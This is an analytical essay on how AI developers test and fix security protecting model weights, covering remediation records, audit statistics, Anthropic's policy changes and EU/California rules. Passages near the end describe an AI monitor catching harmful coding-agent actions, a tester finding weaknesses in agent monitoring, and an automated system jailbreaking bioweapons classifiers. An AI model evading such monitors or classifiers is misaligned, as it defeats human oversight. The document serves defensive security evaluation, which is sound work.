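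The developer could offer vetted researchers a reward for stealing a dummy file, perhaps starting at $50,000 and rising every month until somebody succeeded or it reached $1 million. It could make payment more certain by following Apple, which builds "target flags" into its software. Capturing a flag proves how much control a researcher gained, and Apple confirms the reward as soon as it has verified the flag, without waiting for a repair. If somebody stole the dummy file when the reward was $300,000, the developer would know that breaking its security had cost no more than about that much. If nobody had stolen it at $1 million, that would be evidence only about the routes researchers could legally use, and only while the offer stood. RSA once offered up to $200,000 for breaking its encryption keys but withdrew the remaining prizes in 2007, after which the lack of a winner provided no new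 evidence about the keys.

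## Checking that findings were fixed

A test or a bounty report makes model weights safer only if somebody fixes the flaw. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a weapons programme that had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. The next test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but for some reason had not implemented it, and they blamed a contractor's error. Another team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified, according to the defence association AFCEA. GAO picked these cases as examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

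### From report to closure

Suppose testers using a researcher's account open a shared notebook and find a password to another team's checkpoints. Each step from reporting the finding to closing it should leave a record. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could inspect all of these records, and other people could check some of them.

| Step | What goes on record | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
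| Severity rating | The testers' rating, the developer's rating and the reason for any difference | The testers, from their own copy |
| Owner | The person or team responsible for the fix | Management |
| Deadline | The first date and every extension | Management, and customers if their contracts allow it |
| Fix or accepted risk | The change to the system, or a signed decision to live with the flaw | Engineers from another team, or the board for serious accepted risks |
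| Retest | What the retesters tried, when, and whether it worked | The original testers |
| Search for the same flaw elsewhere | Which systems staff searched and what they found | Engineers from another team |

An engineer could mark the finding as closed after only deleting the password from the notebook. That stops later readers from finding it, but anyone who has already copied it can still use it. Replacing the password shuts them out, and restricting what the password gives access to limits the damage if somebody pastes the new one into another notebook.

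FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, distinguishes "mitigation", which reduces a flaw's risk or impact, from "remediation", which eliminates the flaw (*Vulnerability Detection and Response*, 2026).

A developer may have good reason to delay a fix. Replacing the password might interrupt a training run that has six weeks left. Officials on one weapons programme told GAO they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. If the developer waits, the record should state who accepted the risk, what protects the checkpoints in the meantime and when the decision expires. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to list a flaw as "accepted", with an explanation, if they have not eliminated or fully mitigated it within 192 days of evaluating it.

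Someone other than the person who fixed the flaw should retest it by repeating the attack, preferably someone whose next contract doesn't depend on a good result. The tester should also try variations of the attack. OpenAI's July 2026 repair of its package service would probably have passed a retest that only repeated the original steps, even though it left other routes open.

OpenAI has since proposed a more thorough way to check fixes for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that the first stage includes using leading AI models to look for ways around a patch and for related flaws. The proposal grew out of work on PHP, a programming language used by many websites. OpenAI could check repairs to its own research clusters in the same way.

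A reader also needs to know what "closed" means. The Pentagon's inspector general closes a recommendation only after verifying that the organisation carried out the agreed action (DoW OIG, 2026). Until then the recommendation stays open, even if management has agreed to act. In a company's tracking software, an engineer can often close a finding with one click, without anyone checking the fix.

The European Union's DORA rules for banks require a remediation plan for every finding in a threat-led test. The plan must give the root cause, the proposed measures, the staff responsible, the expected completion date and the risks of doing nothing. The bank sends it to the authority within eight weeks of hearing that the test reports are complete. The plan does not have to include a retest, so the authority could receive a complete plan without knowing whether the repairs work.

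### What the trail adds to the first report

A test report with 40 findings may mean that the defences are poor or that the testers are good. Later records of how the developer handled those findings are easier to interpret because the list of problems is known. They can also show whether the developer prevents the same problems from recurring. If testers find passwords in notebooks three years in a row and staff promptly remove them each time, the closure rate is 100%, but researchers are still pasting passwords into notebooks. An auditor would notice this by counting findings with the same root cause.

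The record of fixes is also easier to publish than the findings. A developer could announce that its staff fixed 10 of 12 serious findings in a median of 16 days and that outside testers confirmed nine of the fixes. A thief would learn very little from that. A current count of serious open flaws is more sensitive because it could encourage thieves to look for them, but the developer could publish it a few months later.

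Anthropic already uses a method that would make such figures harder to manipulate. Its models find flaws in other people's open-source software, and it publishes a "hash" of each finding, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. When it later releases the details, readers can check that they match the fingerprint. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the hashed text includes the original severity ratings, so readers can tell if Anthropic has since revised one.

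A developer could do the same for flaws in its own systems and let an auditor open the sealed findings a year later. The method can't prove that the developer listed every finding, so the testers should separately confirm how many they reported.

### How often findings stay open

In 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general checked what had happened to weaknesses found by the US military's own red teams. According to Nextgov's *DOD’s Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon’s Watchdog Says* (2020), the review followed up on a report from eight years earlier. The organisations concerned had agreed with all of that report's recommendations, but they still did not consistently fix the weaknesses or enter the unfixed ones in their action plans. The public summary omits how many they fixed, so we can't calculate a fix rate from it.

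State auditors in Australia do publish counts of how many findings were fixed. Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems 2025* (2025) covers 372 weaknesses in government IT controls that auditors had raised in earlier years. Staff had resolved 186, were still working on 27 and had not resolved 159, or 43%. They had resolved 52% of the 46 weaknesses rated significant and 50% of the other 326, so a serious rating seems to have made little difference to whether a weakness was fixed. Among bodies other than departments, 57% of the significant weaknesses had been open for more than two years. One reason was that some fixes did not fully address the problem, which a retest should reveal.

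Western Australia's auditor reports a different figure, the share of a given year's weaknesses that were already present in an earlier year. The table draws on two of the auditor's reports, WA Auditor General (2023) and an earlier one on state bodies, and on two news articles, IDM's *WA Local Governments Lag on Cyber, Audit Warns* (2026) and techpartner.news' *WA auditor general calls out cyber weaknesses in higher education*.

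| Audit | Organisations | Weaknesses | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bodies, 2020–21 | 54 | 526 | 49% |
| Local governments, 2021–22 | 53 | 324 | 69% |
| Local governments, 2025 | 68 | 333 | 60% |
| Universities and colleges, 2025 | 9 | 73 | 64% |

These percentages can be high even when an organisation fixes nearly all its known weaknesses. If it fixes 90 of 100 weaknesses and the auditor then finds five new ones, 10 of the 15 weaknesses on the new list (67%) are old. Queensland's 43% is therefore the better estimate of how often a known weakness stays open.

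Neither state's figure is a forecast for an AI developer. The auditors mostly examined ordinary controls, such as removing old accounts, in organisations that often run outdated systems. A leading AI company has more money and better engineers. But Queensland's auditor also blames staff turnover, reorganisation and poor supervision of suppliers, and a company that grows quickly and rents much of its computing can have all these problems.

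Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. In May the figures were 97 patches for 1,596 flaws, or 6%, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Many of the flaws had been waiting longer by November, so the rise doesn't show that maintainers had become faster. Some of the reports may also have been wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside firm's review. These figures don't measure how quickly Anthropic fixes its own systems.

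### Forty findings and 20 retests

A hypothetical developer receives 40 findings and marks 36 as closed, so it could announce a closure rate of 90%. Retesters check the fixes for 20 of the 36 and can still exploit four of those flaws.

If the 20 were a random sample, their 20% failure rate is a fair estimate for all 36. About seven repairs then failed: the four that the retesters caught and about three of the 16 they didn't test. Adding the four findings that the developer never closed, about 11 of the original 40 are still open, and the developer has fixed about 72%. Because the sample is small, the number of failed repairs could be from four to 13 at 95% confidence, so the developer can say that it has fixed between 23 and 32 of the 40 findings.

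Unless the 20 retested repairs were chosen at random, the four failures among them show only that between four and 20 of all 36 repairs failed. If the engineers chose which repairs to retest, they probably picked ones they trusted, and the other 16 may have a higher failure rate. If the retesters chose the repairs that looked weakest, the failure rate among the other 16 is probably below 20%.

Combining the two methods works well when some findings matter much more than others. Suppose that 10 of the 36 findings lie on a path to the weights. The retesters check all 10, plus 10 drawn at random from the other 26, and find that four fixes failed, all in the first group. The developer then knows that 40% of its most important fixes failed, and can be about 95% confident that no more than five of the other 26 did. Reporting only that 80% of retested fixes held would be badly misleading, because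 it would hide the higher failure rate among the findings that matter most.

Retesting a sample makes sense when there are thousands of findings, but with only 36 repairs, the developer should retest them all. The testers have already written down how each attack works, so repeating it usually takes much less time than finding it did.

### Measures and how to misuse them

Someone judging a developer's repairs should ask for these figures, broken down by the severity that the testers first assigned:

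- the share of closed findings that someone other than the fixer retested, how they were selected and how many repairs held;
- the median number of days to a confirmed fix, counting findings that are still open;
- the number of findings that staff reopened, or that came back under a new name with the same cause;
- the number of accepted risks, who accepted each one (by role) and when the decision expires;
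- the number of severity ratings that changed after the first report, and who changed them.

A median time to fix that excludes open findings can make a slow developer look fast. If staff fix 40% of findings in ten days and the other 60% are still open after 300 days, the median is ten days for the fixed findings but more than 300 days for all findings.

The number of reopened findings is useful only alongside the share of fixes that were retested. Zero reopened findings may mean that every fix worked or that nobody checked, while a developer that retests strictly will have some failures to report.

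The main objection to such measures is that a manager whose bonus depends on the closure rate will close the easy findings first and argue that the difficult ones are minor. This is a good reason to distrust a single overall percentage. In Queensland, the overall percentage would have been almost the same whether or not staff had fixed the significant weaknesses, because those made up only an eighth of the total.

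Keeping a flaw's first severity rating on record makes it harder to hide a downgrade. FedRAMP requires providers to report both the current and past estimates of a flaw's impact. But ratings also affect deadlines, so providers still have a motive to rate flaws low from the start. FedRAMP lets them judge whether a flaw is likely to be exploitable, and warns that those who routinely dismiss flaws without careful thought are more likely to be attacked through one.

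Trying to fix every finding can also be a mistake. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer lower-risk ones. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that is exposed, already under attack, open to automated exploitation and able to give an attacker full control (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). An agency that follows this order well may fix a smaller share of its findings than one that spends its time on trivial flaws.

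Repeating the whole attack after the repairs would be a harder test of weight security to game than any percentage of findings fixed. The testers would return to the same researcher's account and try again to reach the dummy weights. Closing 36 minor findings would not stop them if the other four still connected the account to the storage. The DORA rules already require testers and defenders to replay the attack together, but this must happen within ten weeks of the end of the active phase, which is too early to check most large repairs.

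### What outsiders can see at AI developers

OpenAI discloses some security flaws through the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its November policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers flaws that were reported by outsiders and discovered "outside OpenAI’s standard internal security processes". Findings by its own staff don't qualify, and a hired penetration tester's probably don't either. OpenAI generally assigns CVE records to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its servers, and it excludes misconfigurations.

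These rules make sense for a catalogue that mainly tells customers what to update. But the weights are on OpenAI's servers, and a thief could reach them through a misconfigured permission, so the catalogue will rarely list the flaws that matter most for weight theft. A short list of public records is no evidence that OpenAI has few such flaws or fixes them quickly.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic gained the authority to issue CVE records for software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Because services are included, Anthropic can issue records for server flaws, but it doesn't have to. The existing records for its coding tool, Claude Code, show what a useful entry looks like. One in NVD includes a severity score of 7.1 out of 10 and a note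 that Anthropic forced users of the vulnerable versions to update.

Outsiders sometimes dispute Anthropic's severity ratings. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, says that the company closed two of three reported Claude Code flaws as informational, although all three received CVE numbers. This is one critic's account, but it shows why a count of closed reports should include the reporter's severity rating beside the developer's. Anthropic's detailed public ledger would not settle such a dispute, because it covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A separate policy governs reports about Anthropic's own software.

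In November 2024, Google said it would issue CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud products even when customers had nothing to update. This covers some server flaws, but a mistaken permission on an internal research cluster would not normally count as a flaw in a cloud product.

The most complete records of fixes may soon be ones that the public can't read. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform had FedRAMP authorisation. From 7 December 2026, FedRAMP requires approved providers to report at least monthly to the agencies and others who need the information. The reports must include when the provider detected and evaluated each flaw, how its rating changed, whether it is overdue and how the case ended. FedRAMP (2026) allows a grace period until 7 March 2027 and will then revoke the certification of services that don't comply.

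These reports will still provide limited evidence about weight security. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes the authorised products as particular versions of the two services, so the reports may not cover a research cluster. FedRAMP also rates a flaw by the harm it could do to government customers. On a literal reading, a flaw that let a thief copy the weights without affecting any agency could get the lowest of the five ratings, for which FedRAMP sets no repair deadline.

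## What developers publish about their security tests

The reports that FedRAMP requires will go to government customers, so most other people have to judge a developer by its policies, risk reports and announcements. A developer may use these to state an aim, list its controls or mention that it tests them, but only a test result shows how the controls held up against someone trying to get past them.

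Developers vary in how much they commit to in their stated security aims. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI claimed that its security would stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. A single such theft by a criminal gang would refute that claim. In its own 2025 framework, Meta promised to prevent the theft of models at its highest risk level as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That promise is harder to refute, because Meta could decide after a theft that a missing control had been commercially impracticable.

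### Anthropic's promises since 2023

Anthropic has published successive versions of its security policy since 2023, so readers can see how its claims have changed. It groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) said that at ASL-3, non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights and states should be unable to steal them "without significant expense". A year later, the company added testing plans that it called non-binding. According to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), it intended to hire a range of outside penetration testers and red teams to simulate sophisticated attacks, including theft by insiders and tampering with suppliers' software. It also planned to stage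 physical intrusions and plant fake model weights as bait.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop, which narrowed the claim that security tests would have to support. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

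"Sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access, not skill. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the launch, reprints the definition of a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. A researcher with no hacking ability who loads models every day would qualify. But Anthropic's claim still covers a criminal who steals that researcher's password, because he is an outsider. A test that starts from a researcher's account is therefore relevant to the claim when it imitates the use of a stolen account, but not when it imitates a dishonest researcher.

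The same document quotes the policy's audit requirements. Anthropic expected audits to include "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by red-teamers who were well known in the industry and had won recognition in competitions. It did not specify a minimum number of days, the testers' starting access or a pass mark.

Anthropic then described how it met the standard. It had introduced more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs. It had used red-team exercises to look for gaps in its controls, and outside auditors had suggested important improvements to an early design. It promised to work more often with "world-class penetration testers and security red teamers". It also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some controls evidently had them. Anthropic did not name any testing firm or give the dates, scope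 or results of the tests.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the lists of required controls as too rigid, and its main text no longer requires penetration tests. Anthropic does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and a generous reader could take this to include the testing described in 2025. It also promises either to keep its practices consistent with its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy changes. Under that rule, Anthropic would have to report abandoning a control listed in a risk report, but not a testing programme that it had never described there.

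### Ten controls without a test

The risk report that Anthropic published the same month has an appendix on weight security, which lists ten controls:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments;
- approval by a second employee for access to weights;
- a ban on unapproved software on staff devices;
- hardware security keys for logging in;
- a rule that only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights;
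- restrictions on where cloud storage can hold weights;
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts;
- barriers between networks of different sensitivity;
- central monitoring that looks for unusual activity;
- rejection of sensitive operations requested from unapproved network locations.

These are sensible measures, and several would have hindered the red teams described in earlier sections. The appendix lists no tester, test date or test result for any of them.

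Anthropic says its controls are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days, or sophisticated insiders. Its claim therefore covers the criminal gang in RAND's OC3 class, but not the employee with real access whom RAND puts in the same class, and it does not cover OC4.

A list of controls also gives little idea of how widely they apply. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a hardening campaign that began in early April, weeks after the February list. The company had since reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and begun requiring internal services to verify each other's identity. Someone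 who read in February that Anthropic limited outgoing data and separated its networks would probably not have guessed that this work was still to be done.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer. The criteria could have served as a kind of test, but Anthropic did not publish them, and it did not report that an outside team had tried to access the model weights afterwards.

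*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's detailed reading of that report, describes the same ten controls as the February report and much the same exclusions. It also cites Anthropic's statement that no leading developer can yet stop state attackers who use new zero-day attacks. The blog's account of the appendix includes no test of the controls, but it mentions that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

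Those caveats matter to anyone relying on particular controls. If the caveats are equally likely to fall on any of the ten controls, the chance that neither the outgoing data limit nor the second-person approval has a caveat is (4/10) × (3/9), or about 13%. In February, Anthropic had marked a redaction on only one of the ten, the second-person approval. The controls may have gained exceptions since then, or Anthropic may have become more willing to admit to them.

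### Where Anthropic does publish results

Anthropic publishes results for tests of other safeguards. In February, it reported how well an AI supervisor caught harmful actions by the coding agents its staff use. The supervisor flagged 91% of 187 synthetic examples of subtle attacks and 98% of 46 examples from an outside red team. Anthropic also said that human review of the agents' commands seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant.

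The security blog describes an even more useful disclosure from August. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

| What the developer tested | Tester | Scope | Duration | Result | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
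| Anthropic's ASL-3 security (May 2025) | Outside experts, unnamed | "Infrastructure and product" | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's ten weight controls (February 2026) | None mentioned | None | None | None | None |
| OpenAI's infrastructure (March 2025) | SpecterOps | Corporate, cloud and production systems | "Continuous", hours not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents (early 2026) | A METR staff member | The monitoring system | Three weeks | Several new weaknesses | Some |
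| Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers (2026) | In-house automated system | Three generations of classifiers | 24 to 48 hours | Better attacks than a bounty produced | Not given |

The METR entry comes closest to what a reader needs, but it is only a sentence or two long, and Anthropic left details of the monitoring system's weaknesses out of the public version.

Anthropic also gives more detail about some incidents than about its penetration tests. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a platform to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They got no weights. According to the blog, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for roughly two weeks. The 90-minute figure excludes the time Anthropic took to notice the problem, which would matter more if someone were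 slowly copying weights.

### "World-class internal red-teaming"

Anthropic's roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, included "World-class internal red-teaming". Anthropic declared this goal complete on 19 October 2026, more than two months ahead of its target. The title alone might suggest that the company had built an excellent team for attacking its own network.

The goal was about misuse, and Anthropic placed it under "Safeguards", separate from "Security", in the May version of the roadmap. Anthropic described a method of finding jailbreaks that would outperform the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty.

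Anthropic built an automated system to get past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and compared its results with those of human bounty participants. The comparison used eight questions from bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, each paired with three generations of classifiers, for 24 pairings. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

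This is a strong result for the attacking system, since it had to compete with the best of many people each time. The 24 pairings are less independent than they look, because they reuse the same eight questions and the classifiers are probably similar. Anthropic itself judged whether the system's findings were more substantial overall than the bounty's. It has promised a fuller account.

A win for the attacker also means the classifiers had weaknesses that the bounty participants had not fully exploited. The roadmap entry doesn't cover what Anthropic did with the findings, which determines whether users are safer. None of this is evidence about weight theft, although it suggests Anthropic could build a similar system to attack its storage permissions continuously.

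### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Some outside critics have argued that Anthropic was not meeting its own security standard. Anthropic had promised that ASL-3 weights would be highly protected against most attackers, explicitly including corporate espionage teams. It serves its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, and some of those companies' employees control the machines that hold usable weights. The critics count hundreds of people with the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, and doubt that Anthropic is highly protected against an espionage team drawn from that group.

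The main reply is that another company's staff are sophisticated insiders, whom the policy excludes, because they can get access to systems that process the weights. Critics object that most readers would not expect "insider" to include people who work for another company.

The policy's wording partly supports each side. Its definition of a sophisticated insider does not require the person to work for Anthropic, but the definition appears in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which most people would take to mean Anthropic's own. The policy also does not specify whether the standard covers an attacker who fits both a covered category and an excluded one. For example, a cloud engineer who copies the weights for her employer's AI team is part of a corporate espionage team, which the standard covers, but she is arguably also a sophisticated insider, a category the standard does not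 cover.

The reply is a little weaker because it relies on the broad exclusion that Anthropic adopted eight days before it launched its first ASL-3 model. Under the earlier wording, an ordinary cloud administrator with no link to a state would have been much harder to exclude.

Another answer is that there are two kinds of access. A provider's technician may have permission to move encrypted weights to a new machine, with every step logged. Being able to operate on the weights without extensive logging is far more dangerous, and it would be reasonable to treat any use of that access as a security breach. If only a few people have it, the critics' figure of hundreds is too high, but outsiders don't know how many do.

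In the 2025 report, Anthropic says that partners who host its models must have equivalent controls, including penetration testing and protection against insiders. The requirement is right, but Anthropic published no results from any partner's tests. A test in which the testers started with a cloud administrator's rights would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about the footnote. Even if the exclusion means that Anthropic complied with its policy, it doesn't make the weights any safer from the excluded people.

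### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories have to define which attackers their security should withstand, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The code lists independent security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties among the ways to check the defences, but signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

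Signatories to the code give the details mainly to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive information, so the office may learn much more about a developer's tests than the developer's customers do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe their cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law does not require developers to commission a penetration test or publish the result of one.

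The law prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it implements its framework, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. The developer may redact a published document to protect its cybersecurity, but it must describe the redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. After a theft, investigators could compare what the developer knew with what it told the public.

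These rules may also encourage developers to be vague. "We conduct regular penetration tests" is almost impossible to disprove, while "testers attacked all five places where we store weights" would be disproved if somebody found a sixth.

### Why results stay private, and what silence can mean

Developers' best reason for keeping security test reports secret is that the details could help someone steal the model weights. Anthropic reserves its unredacted roadmap for its full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps govern the company, and says it removes details that would reveal too much about its current protections. The risk of helping a thief is a good reason to withhold an unfixed flaw or the layout of a network, but a much weaker reason to withhold the name of the testing firm, the number of days it worked or the share of serious findings that outsiders later confirmed as fixed.

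Lawyers have their own reasons to oppose publication, because if a developer publishes a finding and a thief later uses a similar flaw, customers and shareholders can argue that the company knew about the danger. Contracts with cloud providers and testing firms may also forbid publication. Before the work begins, when neither side knows whether the result will be embarrassing, a developer could negotiate permission to publish a short summary.

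A developer's silence after a security test is stronger evidence of a bad result if the developer usually publishes good ones. Suppose that half of all tests end well and that a developer never publishes a bad result. If it publishes 90% of its good results, the chance that an unpublished test went well is only about 9% (0.05/0.55). If it publishes 10% of them, the chance is about 47% (0.45/0.95), which is close to the 50% chance for any test.

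Anthropic is probably closer to the second case. It has disclosed embarrassing failures elsewhere, including the months when its biological-weapons classifiers were not running on some traffic. A company that hid only bad news would probably not have disclosed this, so Anthropic's silence about tests of its weight security looks more like a general policy than a sign of a disastrous result. But a general policy of silence would also give readers no grounds to assume that the tests went well.

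An outside reviewer who sees the private material can partly solve the problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic and still publicly criticized the February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about those risks. The review covered AI that automates research, not weight security.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and has significant redactions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must have experience with evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities. Someone could have that experience without ever having attacked a network, so a review of weight security would also need a different kind of expert. Since April 2026, Anthropic's governing trust has been able to request a review in other cases.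 thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

### Five sentences, graded

The sentences below are invented. The grades reflect how much a reader would learn from each about weight security, whether the news is good or bad.

| Sentence | Grade |
|---|---|
| "We conduct regular penetration tests." | E |
| "Leading outside experts regularly test the systems that protect our model weights." | D |
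| "In March, Firm X spent six weeks attacking two of the five places where we store weights." | C |
| "In March, Firm X spent six weeks attacking two of the five places where we store weights, starting from a researcher's account, and did not obtain them." | B |
| "In March, Firm X spent six weeks attacking two of the five live systems where we store weights, starting from a researcher's account and without our defenders' knowledge. On day nine it copied a dummy file out of our network. We closed that route, and in June Firm Y spent three weeks trying that route and variations of it, and failed." | A |

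The E sentence doesn't identify what was tested, so it would be true even if a company had only tested an unrelated system, such as its careers website, twice. From the D sentence, readers can at least learn what the target was and that outsiders did the work. Anthropic's 2025 wording belongs roughly at this level. The word "leading" adds nothing readers can check.

A reader of the C sentence can begin to work out what the test could have found. The scope leaves out three of the five places. Firm X also now risks its reputation if the statement is wrong. OpenAI's announcement about SpecterOps falls between D and C because it named the firm but did not mention weights.

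Sentence B adds the testers' starting access and a result, but not what stopped them, so it should lower a reader's estimate of the risk only slightly.

The A sentence shows that the testers were good enough to find a route, that the developer let them attempt the transfer, and that a different firm checked the repair. A company's communications staff would probably prefer any of the other sentences, because this one reports that the testers succeeded. The test still left out three storage places, and the sentence would be better if it included when the defenders first noticed.
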